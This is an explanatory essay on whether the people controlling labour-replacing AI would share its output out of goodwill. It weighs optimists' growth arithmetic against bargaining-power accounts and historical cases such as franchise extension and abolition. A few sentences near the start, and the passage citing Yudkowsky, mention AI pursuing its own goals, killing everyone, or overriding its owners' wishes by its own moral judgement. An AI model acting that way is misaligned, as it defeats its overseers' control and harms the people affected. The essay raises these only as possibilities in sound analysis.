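# Whether the goodwill of those who control powerful AI can be relied on to distribute its benefits

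## What it would mean to depend on the goodwill of AI controllers

Most households live on what their members earn by working. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people, would take that income away from most of these households. Food, housing and medicine need not run short, since the machines would go on producing them, very likely in larger amounts. But the people, companies or governments that control powerful AI systems ("controllers") would decide what those systems produce and who receives it. If people without work have no other leverage over the controllers, they depend on goodwill, meaning the willingness to benefit others when the giver gains nothing by it and isn't compelled to give.

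Writers on the future of AI disagree about how bad it would be to depend on the goodwill of those who control it. Some think it would be fairly safe, because a far richer economy could keep everyone in comfort on a tiny fraction of what its richest members own. Others think that people who can no longer withhold work, taxes or military service will get little or nothing, whatever the controllers promise beforehand.

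### What has to be true first

The question arises only on three assumptions, and any of them could turn out false.

Relying on the goodwill of AI controllers assumes, among other things, that AI systems do what their controllers want. An owner's generosity helps nobody if the AI pursues its own goals. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the chance that AI kills everyone as his first reason to doubt forecasts of permanent inequality. He also considered a more benign possibility, in which developers let the AI act on its own moral judgement and it reduces inequality regardless of what its owners prefer. He was not optimistic about that, because a company always has an interest in telling its AI to obey the company, and a government in telling it to obey the government. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez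 that nobody currently gets to decide what values the strongest systems have, because nobody has worked out how to instil them.

People's work also has to lose nearly all its market value, which is a stronger condition than machines being very good. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that machines and workers have so far needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each new one falls. Labour becomes relatively scarce, and wages rise without anyone intending it. This mechanism fails once a machine can swing the hammer. Extra capital then needs no extra workers and stays useful as it multiplies, so the owners' share of all income, which has moved between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, climbs towards the whole. But if AI does a great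 deal and people remain indispensable for some important goods, demand for labour could shoot up, and workers' share of income could rise with it.

Trammell and Patel believe that full automation is coming but decline to say when. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, is more doubtful. He criticised AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which governments slow AI down and share out the proceeds. In his critique, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes at length, he complained that the scenario's economic model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to deploy and able to replace almost all labour. A commenter on the exchange added that buyers may keep paying extra for things a person made. If either of them is right, many people will still have something to sell, at least for a good while.

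The remaining assumption is that a few people control powerful AI. Power in general is still far less concentrated than that. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile of the problem for people choosing careers, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 per cent, though almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The profile also lists ways AI could leave power spread out: no developer pulls far ahead, more firms reach the frontier because huge training runs come to matter less, or competition keeps putting strong models in consumers' hands.

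Control of the strongest AI systems is already much narrower than control of the economy. In July 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to them. Governments also have some power over AI companies. In a reply to Krier, the AI Futures Project claimed that an American president can already commandeer an AI company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block a model's deployment. One reader objected that trying would do the government considerable political damage and that it might lose in court. It is therefore unclear whether executives or officials would end up in control.

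### How people come to have things

People receive goods in roughly four ways, and the same monthly sum could come by any of them. It could be a wage, paid in exchange for something the payer wants. It could come from a binding claim to a share, such as a shareholder's dividend or a statutory pension, which the recipient can enforce even if the giver's mind changes. It could be a gift, given out of goodwill. Or it could be a payment to keep people from causing trouble.

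Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people expect their dinner not "from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker" but "from their regard to their own interest". The butcher may well be kind, but his customers get their food through exchange and don't have to rely on his kindness. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies this point to the industrial economy. Machinery multiplied what one worker could produce by ten or a thousand, but it produced nothing without workers, so owners still needed them. Owners also came to want workers who were literate and who could be their customers. According to the essay, prosperity spread because making other people better off was the best way to get rich, and also through a lot of strife.

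Smith's sentence never covered everyone, since parents feed their children and most of the very old and the severely disabled have little to sell. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, observe that essentially every developed country maintains large transfers to groups whose labour the market does not value highly, and they take this as evidence that such transfers could continue indefinitely. But very little of this is charity. In the United States, charity redistributes about 2 per cent of income and government about 25 per cent, according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. Outside the family, market societies have used goodwill to fill the gaps left by wages and laws, and AI that replaces labour would remove the wages.

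People might then have to rely much more on laws to secure their share of the benefits, and some laws create a firmer claim than others. Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI's output by how much control each gives citizens over the machines. Philanthropy gives none. A universal basic income, cash that the government pays to everyone, gives a little, because citizens vote for the people who tax and regulate the firms. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, and "universal basic capital" makes each citizen one. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving every citizen a switch that shuts down a specific piece of equipment, so that people could turn off machines much as strikers now withdraw their labour.

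Few people hold a serious claim of this kind today. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American share ownership at well over 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. Ownership is even more concentrated in the private start-ups where much of the AI wealth is growing.

A claim can also become a gift in practice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a tax on capital to pay for a basic income. The tax would be legally binding, but *The benevolence of the butcher* treats it as relying on benevolence, on the ground that nobody could hold the owners to it once they needed nothing from the public. Whatever its legal form, whether a payment is a claim or a gift depends on who could still enforce it if the payer wanted to stop.

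Payment to keep the peace is easy to mistake for goodwill because the money looks the same and the giver has every reason to call it generosity. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (May 2026) described money meant to help workers and communities through the disruption and to test new ways of sharing AI's gains "before the backlash hardens". That money is at least partly a payment for quiet. In the same week, Senator Elizabeth Warren was calling for new taxes on wealth and data centres, which would give the public a claim to a share of the gains. A forum post about a book, *Job-Less Utopia*, is optimistic partly because, at the limit, fear of disorder would compel even reluctant owners to share. A commenter replied that owners could build robot armies instead. The motive matters because payments to keep the peace, unlike gifts from goodwill, can be expected to stop or shrink once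 the recipients become harmless.

### Whether some give, whether it reaches everyone, whether it lasts

Much of the optimism about controllers rests on a short argument, which a commenter made under Rose Hadshar's forum notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*. The commenter argues that AI will bring unimaginable wealth, and that some people who are at least somewhat altruistic will probably end up with a considerable part of it. These people will then give up a tiny share, perhaps a millionth, rather than watch the largest humanitarian catastrophe in history.

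Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that some controllers will give. One reader replied by asking why all the poor should end up under the protection of the generous, and not "somewhere else under the power of someone less altruistic". Another thought that controllers might well give early on but would stop as the gap between them and everyone else widened. People often confuse three separate claims: that some controllers will give, that the giving will reach everyone at an adequate level, and that it will last.

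These claims need quite different evidence. One generous billionaire is enough to show that some will give, and there are candidates. Alexander points to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give away a tenth of what he has.

Giving will reach everyone only if nearly all controllers are generous, or if a few generous ones are rich enough to provide for the whole world and the others let them. The commenter with the four-step argument relied on the second possibility and asked what the callous would gain by interfering. Nobody in the thread gave a very concrete answer, though one reply pointed to European colonisers, who found moral reasons for slavery once it was profitable. A more ordinary difficulty is that giving may favour some countries over others. Even in *AI 2040*, which was written as a hopeful scenario, non-Americans receive a smaller dividend than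 Americans, and according to a reader of the *Job-Less Utopia* post, the only reason the scenario's appendix gives is plausibility. Help may also come late. Alexander, who expects enough giving in the end, concedes in Astral Codex Ten that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to make help cheap.

Alexander's apparent disagreement with Trammell and Patel is partly about what to measure when judging whether an outcome is "adequate". Alexander considers whether people stay as well off in absolute terms as they are today, while Trammell and Patel are mostly concerned with who ends up owning what fraction of everything. A world in which everyone lives well but a few thousand families own nearly everything would meet Alexander's standard and still confirm Trammell and Patel's fears.

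Whether the giving persists depends on generous controllers staying generous, staying in control and being followed by generous successors. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. A kind founder can lose the company, or die and leave it to someone else. Trammell and Patel mention that AI might let owners control their fortunes more fully after death, or never die at all, which would preserve the wishes of generous and ungenerous owners alike.

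Trammell and Ho describe an arrangement that might keep donors giving. Robot-owners who value one another's cooperation could each cooperate only if the others pay something every year to the rest of the population. Each owner would then have a selfish reason to pay, so this is not quite goodwill, but the recipients would have no more power than before. A shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end the payments without the recipients having any say. Trammell and Ho call the arrangement a "philanthropic equilibrium" and write that, to their knowledge, no one proposes relying on it. That is compatible with Alexander's optimism, since he expects government welfare to supply part of the money and has never suggested dismantling it.

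### The debate since 2023

*The benevolence of the butcher* appeared in 2023 and grew out of a comment exchange about AI that arrives gradually and stays part of an ordinary economy. On 28 December 2024 Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, published a related argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that labour-replacing AI reduces society's incentives to care about people and entrenches those who already have power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less anything a person can.) Alexander replied in January 2025 with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, which contains his list of doubts. The doubt he found "pretty likely" to prove right was that governments would intervene.

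In their essay of 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that, unless the rich become unprecedentedly philanthropic, only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from growing extreme. Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026. His post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* made fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass". After readers objected, he restated his view more soberly in that month's open thread. He also wrote there that coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people were serious concerns, distinct from the worry about being poor.

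In July 2026, the *AI 2040* scenario, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, shifted the argument from what owners would do to what governments should make them do. Its "citizen's dividend" rises, in Astral Codex Ten's summary, from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Krier objected that the plan would give the state the means of repression, and that past horrors came more often through states than through commerce. The plan's defenders replied that it spreads power across more companies and countries and opens AI research to public view. Neither side persuaded the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, found that the loudest objection was a more basic one, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is not coming any time soon.

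## The case that cheap goods make a little generosity enough

Optimists argue that if the economy grows large enough, keeping everybody fed, housed and healthy will take up so little of it that even a mostly selfish owner would barely notice the expense. The argument is appealing largely because it doesn't require the people who control AI to be good.

### How little altruism the argument needs

The four-step argument under Rose Hadshar's September 2025 notes was that some slightly altruistic people will be rich enough to prevent a catastrophe at almost no cost to themselves. The commenter who set it out had heard it from others and wasn't sure how far to believe it, but pointed out that it doesn't need saints who are also billionaires. Very altruistic people who are fairly well off would do, and so would very rich people who are slightly altruistic. This can be put as a multiplication:

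(share of all wealth that altruists own) × (fraction of it they give) ≥ (cost of providing for everyone) ÷ (all wealth)

If altruists own a tenth of all wealth and give away a hundredth of what they own, a thousandth of all wealth reaches other people. Economic growth shrinks the share of wealth needed to provide for those people, so it would be enough for altruists to give away a smaller fraction of their wealth or to own a smaller share of the total.

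An older, academic version of this argument appears in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), which uses the name "epsilon-magnanimity" for a willingness to spend a minute fraction of one's resources on things other people value. (Mathematicians use epsilon for an arbitrarily small quantity.) A poor state that gives 0.1 per cent of its output in foreign aid achieves little more than one that gives nothing. But an extremely rich state might give everyone in the world an excellent life with the same percentage. Going from zero to 0.1 per cent would then matter enormously, while going from 0.1 to 10 per cent might matter little.

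They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's taste for meat and slightly about animals. While her country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the country gets richer, she eventually legislates against it. Caring more about animals would only make her do so sooner, though if she didn't care about them at all, she never would.

Bostrom and colleagues propose epsilon-magnanimity as a goal and don't predict that controllers will have it. They also restrict it to aims that have a little support, face no direct opposition and lose out only because resources are scarce. Feeding strangers meets those conditions if controllers are merely selfish, but not if some of them want other people poor or dependent, because growth also gives those controllers more means to get their way.

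In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who have no capital and whose work has no market value will live on charity, public or private, or die. Falling prices won't save them, since someone with no income can't buy bread at any price. But he thinks supporting them would cost little relative to total wealth, and that a very small tax would keep everyone alive in great material comfort. He says this only for the sake of argument, since he doubts that people would still control such an economy or that anyone would keep respecting their property rights.

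### Checking the sums

Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten that after 100-fold growth, which he likens to the Industrial Revolution, redistributing 1 per cent of wealth would keep everyone as well off as today. After million-fold growth, on the scale of colonising the solar system, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. He expects the world to redistribute enough, since American charity already redistributes 2 per cent of income and American government 25 per cent.

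The arithmetic is correct. If an economy grows 100-fold, its entire former output equals a hundredth of its current output. The commenter who gave the four-step argument guessed that a millionth of someone's wealth might suffice. That guess uses the same arithmetic but assumes much more growth, and a millionth would be far too little after 100-fold growth.

"As well off as today" could mean an equal share of today's world output or each person's present income. Bostrom and colleagues put world output in 2017 at about $17,000 per person, after adjusting for price differences between countries. Equal shares would therefore make most of humanity richer and most Americans much poorer. The same money could keep everyone at their present income only if donors paid Americans several times what they paid Indians. The 2 and 25 per cent are also American figures, and most of that money stays in the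 United States. If AI wealth is concentrated in one or two countries, everyone else depends on what those countries give to foreigners, which is far less.

Alexander had earlier joked, also in Astral Codex Ten, that the worst outcome for his readers under rule by oligarchs would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, thanks to Amodei's pledge to give away 10 per cent. By the multiplication above, for that pledge alone to keep the whole world at today's average, Amodei would need to own a tenth of everything after 100-fold growth, but only one part in 100,000 after million-fold growth.

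Bostrom and colleagues set a higher target and reach a similar answer. They ask when 5 per cent of world output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. That would take about $300 trillion for 7.6 billion people, so world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the roughly six doublings needed would take 210 years. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that after human-level AI the economy could double every year or even every month.

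Rudolf Laine relies on a much smaller group of givers. He calculates that if American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on foreigners and nobody else helped, then after 16 doublings of their wealth they could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 65,536, which he rounds to 70,000. He doesn't give the starting figure, but his sum is right if the billionaires begin with about $6 trillion, which is roughly what they owned when he wrote. Giving $500,000 to each of eight billion people would take $4 quadrillion, or about 1 per cent of what $6 trillion becomes after 16 doublings.

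Laine's $500,000 is a single payment. Invested at 4 per cent above inflation, it would yield $20,000 a year, a little more than today's world average. The amount also depends heavily on growth. After 100-fold growth, 1 per cent of the same billionaires' wealth would give each person a single payment of about $760. Alexander's 1 per cent would keep everyone at today's standard of living after the same growth, because it is a share of all wealth rather than of what one small group owns. The two sums would be close if that group came to own nearly everything. Extreme concentration of ownership would therefore increase both what private generosity could achieve and how much people needed it.

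Unlike Alexander, Laine specifies that he measures wealth by what it can buy for human needs. If a fortune doubles because computer chips have become more valuable, but food and housing have also become more expensive, he doesn't count that as a full doubling. The 16 doublings would take four years if real wealth doubled every three months. Laine warns that material comfort could still be in doubt if growth is slower than this, or if the arrival of AI strips much of the world of its power.

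### Would the owners want to pay?

People who can afford to be generous may still choose not to be. The usual answer is that they will eventually run out of things they want for themselves. One participant in the discussion of Hadshar's notes argued that a coup becomes less tempting as people come closer to having everything they want for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people value an extra dollar less the more dollars they have, and that the same is true of power. They suggest that most of us would rather be certain of running our own life than accept a 10 per cent chance of running ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of running nobody's.

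This argument is probably right about most people. It is less reassuring when applied to the few who end up controlling powerful AI, because people who are easily satisfied tend to stop competing early. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, do not. Growth also can't satisfy a wish to own more than anybody else.

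An owner who wants nothing more for himself can give painlessly, but he still needs a reason to give. In the four-step argument, that reason has to come from his slight altruism, though even a very slight motive is enough when giving is painless.

Others argue that the cost of helping people falls faster than the motive to help them. One reader made a more cautious version of this argument in a separate online exchange about states that no longer need their citizens' work. The reader accepted that such states gain less from looking after people, but pointed out that the cost of doing so also falls, and that it isn't obvious whether the gain or the cost falls faster.

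Suppose a controller keeps someone comfortable only because that person's work is valuable and the controller is kind. AI removes the value of the work. If the controller will still spend some fixed amount out of kindness, however small, and the cost of providing for the person keeps falling, the cost will eventually drop below that amount and the controller will pay. But if the kindness also fades, as it might when people live ever more separate lives, the cost may never fall below what the controller is willing to spend.

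The reader's evidence for lasting kindness was that some people refuse to eat animals, even though they gain no power by it. That shows concern for others can last without reward. But factory farming continues, because the animals belong to people who aren't vegans. Bostrom's planner could abolish it because she governed everyone, whereas a kind controller may have no authority over the people who need help.

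### Three kinds of giver

Suppose that controllers receive all the world's income and all behave alike, that the population stays the same size, and that everyone else lives on gifts. Suppose also that the world's average income today is $17,000 a year. How much everyone else receives then depends on the rule the controllers follow. They might give 0.1 per cent of whatever they earn. They might give a fixed amount however rich they become, say 2 per cent of today's world output. Or they might only top people up to bare subsistence, say $1,000 a year.

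| The controllers' rule | Income per person after 100-fold growth | Income per person after million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Give 0.1 per cent of income | $1,700 | $17 million |
| Give a fixed amount | $340 | $340 |
| Give until others reach subsistence | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Recipients get richer as the controllers do only if the controllers give a fixed share, and even then the economy has to grow enough for a small share to suffice. At 0.1 per cent, people regain today's average once the economy has grown a thousandfold, or after about ten doublings. After 100-fold growth they have a tenth of that average, and the controllers would have to give 1 per cent to bring them up to it. So 0.1 per cent may do nearly as well as 10 per cent only in extremely rich worlds, as Bostrom and colleagues specify.

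These rules can follow from equally slight kindness. A controller keeps *c*, gives away *x* and puts a small weight *k* on other people. If each doubling of what he keeps pleases him as much as the last, he maximises ln *c* + *k* ln *x*. He does best by giving the fraction *k*/(1 + *k*) of his income, however large it is. If *k* is about a thousandth, he gives about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose he has a project with no natural end, such as settling as many stars as possible, and that each extra dollar advances it as much as the last. He then maximises *c* + *k* ln *x*. He gives until another dollar in gifts is worth the same to him as another dollar for the project, which happens when *x* equals *k*. Once he is rich enough to give that much, further wealth does not increase his gifts. The two cases differ only in whether his other wants weaken as he satisfies them, since his kindness takes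 the same form in both. The optimists' case therefore depends much more on the claim about satisfied wants than it first appears to.

The concern behind the subsistence rule is easily satisfied. A controller may find starvation intolerable but care very little whether people have more than they need to survive. He would prevent the catastrophe in the four-step argument, and most people would still end up far poorer than they are now.

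The claim that goods will be cheap also conflates growth in the controllers' fortune with falling prices, which have different effects under the three rules. If necessities became 50 times cheaper in the money that controllers hand out, a fixed gift of $340 would buy what $17,000 buys today. Under the subsistence rule, the controllers would keep the whole saving, because they give people only enough to survive.

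### What the same land and energy could do instead

A controller who supplies people with land, energy or computing power gives up whatever else he could have done with them, which economists call the opportunity cost. Yudkowsky gives an example in which this cost is small. The owner of a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy by leaving a gap so that daylight still reached the Earth. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, would lose the same proportion of his fortune by giving away $77. Yudkowsky is writing about AI systems that don't care about people, but his arithmetic applies to human owners too.

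Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford to. He would send it if he wanted to, but the size of his fortune explains very little about whether he wants to. Your request is also only one of many possible uses for his money. If he spent $77 on each of a random selection of purposes, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and there are far more possible purposes than that.

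This objection defeats the claim that abundance alone protects people. It weakens the four-step argument much less, because that argument already assumes that some controllers care. Yudkowsky himself allows for that case. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight falling on the Earth, would keep everyone's body going if someone in control wanted it to. A human owner also seems more likely to have a little concern for other people than an AI that doesn't share our feelings.

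People also can't count on trading their work for the land and sunlight they need. In Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two countries both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the theory assumes both parties go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that a person's work is worth more than the resources that keep them alive, just as a horse's work may not cover the cost of its hay.

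The sums also have a weak point once opportunity cost is counted, because not everything gets cheaper. Prices could fall steeply where labour is most of the cost. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview from 2024, considers AI that does a top professional's work on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. The electricity would cost a fraction of a cent per hour. Legal advice, teaching and much of medicine might then cost almost nothing.

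Land on Earth is different because its supply is fixed. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander expects anything in fixed supply to become much more valuable as humanity grows and spreads. Suppose that the land for people's homes and food now costs 5 per cent of world output, and that rents rise as fast as the economy. After 100-fold growth, the same land would still cost 5 per cent of output. Alexander's calculation works only if that share falls to a hundredth of its old level.

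Optimists can answer that technology will make land less necessary. Bostrom and colleagues mention bioengineered substitutes for meat, which might need much less land than animals do. Alexander suggests that people could settle other worlds, whose rulers might compete for subjects by offering them a better life. He also suggests that people could use a basic income to pay for life in virtual worlds. These answers are reasonable if the aim is comfort, but weaker for someone who wants to stay in their own home. Virtual worlds also need computing power, which its owner could use to run more AI.

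Rivalry between controllers can raise the cost of generosity further. Suppose one controller gives away 1 per cent of his wealth every year while an equally rich competitor, earning the same return, reinvests everything. After a century the giver has about 37 per cent as much as the competitor. If he gives a millionth each year, the difference is negligible. Laine worries that competition between humane and less scrupulous states could eventually push spending on people to zero. By this arithmetic, the danger is greatest when growth has been modest and provision is still expensive.

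### Before the growth arrives

Alexander concedes that people in the first industries AI disrupts would have a very bad time, but he thinks this would be temporary and limited to a subset of people. He adds in Astral Codex Ten that the subset might be very large, and that the bad times might outlast people's savings.

His own percentages indicate roughly how much the economy would have to grow before generosity was enough. If everyone had lost their income, supporting them all at today's average would take 25 per cent of output once the economy had quadrupled, the same share the American government redistributes now. It would take 2 per cent, the present rate of charity, only after 50-fold growth. Between those two points, people would need either much more private generosity than today or a government that could still tax the owners. Not all of the government's 25 per cent would be available,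 because much of it already goes to pensioners and patients, and taxes on wages help to pay for it.

Support becomes expensive early, even if most people keep their jobs. If a fifth of the population has lost its income by the time the economy has grown by half, giving those people today's average income would take about 13 per cent of output, more than six times what charity provides.

Owners also have the most to gain from investing their money at this point. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander speculates about returns of roughly 1,000-fold a year in the first few years. If anything like that happened, a donor who waited a year could give about $1,000 for every dollar they could have given at the start, so even a generous owner would have a good reason to wait. Laine expects countries and companies to be competing for capital during this period, and therefore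 thinks that taking it from its owners is unlikely to be a political priority.

Savings would help some people through the hardship. Alexander calculates that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew 100-fold. This assumes that share prices rise as fast as the economy and that the owner never has to sell. Someone who loses their wage in the first year may have to sell their shares to live, and many Americans own none. The hardship may well be temporary for the economy, but people who can't pay for medical treatment now won't be helped by medicine that becomes cheap in ten years.

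## The case that provision follows bargaining power

Critics doubt that generosity ever supplied much of what ordinary people have, although cheap provision makes it affordable. In their view, most people became better off because owners and rulers needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need gave people bargaining power, meaning they could obtain things by withholding work, votes, taxes, military service or peace. AI that replaces labour would remove the need, and the critics expect wages, schools and welfare to disappear along with it, however cheap they have become to provide.

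### Why owners and states have looked after people

Drago and Laine put the argument most bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They claim that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. Goodwill plays no part in their account. In one of their examples, a Silicon Valley employer provides free gourmet meals and does the staff's laundry because good programmers could leave for a competitor, not because a laundry service greatly increases revenue. Governments similarly built schools, roads and courts because more productive citizens yield more tax.

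Laine had been more cautious when he wrote alone in December 2024. He argued that states treat their people well because moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, wealth and technology made help affordable, and industrial states needed skilled, prosperous and fairly free populations to keep up with their rivals. Feudal rulers, by contrast, did best by taking as much as they could from the peasants without killing them, and spending it on war. Laine expects AI to make help even more affordable and to affect moral ideas in complicated ways. But he also expects it to remove the state's self-interested reason to treat its people well, since they wouldn't even be worth exploiting.

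Provision can follow bargaining power without anyone being cruel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because they run on human work, and that this is hard to notice because nobody has seen the alternative. People can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay, and can afford it because they are paid for their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and payments for labour about 60 per cent. If machines take over the work, most people lose their pay and, with it, their influence over what the economy produces.

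### What happens as the need disappears

*The benevolence of the butcher* points out that workers can't withdraw labour that nobody wants, but a strike can fail well before employers stop needing workers. Once AI can cover for the strikers for a few months, the employer can wait until they run out of savings.

In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that this share will rise until governments depend on AI firms much as some now depend on oil. Such a government would gain no extra revenue by educating a child. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents still want human teachers, that demand doesn't give the state a reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them.

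Soldiers and police restrain governments in ways that machines might not. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government that badly mistreats the population from which it recruits risks a coup, or a revolt that its forces decline to stop. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew. Engineers could build robot soldiers that refuse unlawful orders, but only if whoever commissions them wants that.

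Competition between countries then makes spending on people a disadvantage. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a basic income would have to be funded largely by taxes on AI companies, so a country that introduced one could fall behind a country that didn't. It draws on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, which holds that states can keep only the social arrangements that survive competition with other states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, and they favoured a small warrior elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power then spread and economic inequality fell. AI could be more like bronze and favour a small elite.

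This handicap shrinks as provision gets cheaper, as it does for rival controllers. Drago and Laine answer that competition and greed have no natural stopping point, however rich the world becomes. They may well be right, but after enormous growth the cost of provision would decide the outcome only between almost evenly matched rivals.

The usual remedy is for the state to tax AI firms and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They could no longer make demands as taxpayers, and they would have to worry about losing their payments.

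*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable because people would keep some leverage for much of that time and could use it to slow that progress or demand a share of AI's output.

### Why a promise of money may be worth little

If people use their remaining leverage, what they ask for matters. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied an earlier version of this problem, asking why European elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and income inequality, which had been rising, fell sharply between 1871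 and 1901.

In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In most years the poor can't mount a successful revolt, but each year there is a probability *q* that they can. When revolt threatens, the elite can calm the poor by giving them money or the vote. But everyone can foresee that the elite will stop paying as soon as the danger passes, whereas the vote lets the majority set taxes even in years when the poor can't revolt. The elite therefore concedes power when the poor wouldn't believe a promise of money.

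Their equations give a rough value for the promise. Let *β* be the value people put on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, and *q* the chance that revolt threatens in any future year. If revolt threatens this year, transfers paid only in years of threat are worth a fraction 1 − *β* + *βq* of the same transfers paid every year. With *β* at 0.95 and a threat in one year out of ten, the fraction is about 15 per cent. With a threat in eight years out of ten, it is 81 per cent. So a poor majority may settle for money if it can nearly always threaten revolt, but will hold out for the vote if it can do so only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state instead.

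In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if revolt is never possible, the elite pays nothing and keeps the vote to itself. This is the bargaining-power account's gloomiest prediction, but it follows partly from the assumption that members of the elite care only about their own income, so the model doesn't predict what a slightly kind elite would do.

It also has quite different implications for existing democracies, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. A poor majority would therefore go on voting itself transfers even after it had lost the ability to revolt. They defend the assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once political parties exist. But *Theory of Political Transitions* also mentions many Latin American coups aimed specifically at reducing redistribution. Whether AI would make coups easier is uncertain.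 Laine notes that fewer people would have to go along with one, but also that software permissions could restrict the use of an AI army more tightly than social norms restrict the use of a human one.

The historical part of the theory has held up fairly well. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested it on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions abroad as a measure of how threatened each elite felt. Each additional revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major suffrage reform. This is a correlation, but it held after controlling for income, education, urbanisation and war. Unmeasured factors would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

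They also found some evidence that war led to reform, which fits the idea that states rewarded the people who fought for them. An earlier version of *Workers of the world, unite!* reports little support for "modernization theory", which attributes democracy to economic development. If elites gave way mainly out of fear, losing the ability to revolt could matter more than losing work. Even without work, people can still riot, so they would keep some power until governments had automated their police and armies as well.

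### Whether moral ideas follow interest

Controllers might keep providing for people because they believe it is right. On the bargaining-power account, however, moral beliefs adapt to whatever is profitable. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that values change with how a society makes its living. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, whereas industrial states found reasons to value education and personal freedom.

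A commenter under Hadshar's notes offered Atlantic slavery as an example. European Christians had long been fairly hostile to enslaving fellow Christians and had taken little interest in Africa. When their American colonies needed cheap labour, they decided they had a duty to convert Africans while keeping them enslaved. The commenter expected something similar to happen to a basic income. After some years or decades, the people paying for it would ask why they supported a population that did nothing for them, and would find moral reasons to stop.

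Abolition is the obvious test of this claim because it went against a profitable trade. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations. In 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire, at a cost of £20 million, or about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimated that the campaign to suppress the Atlantic trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. It is hard to explain such a large cost as self-interest.

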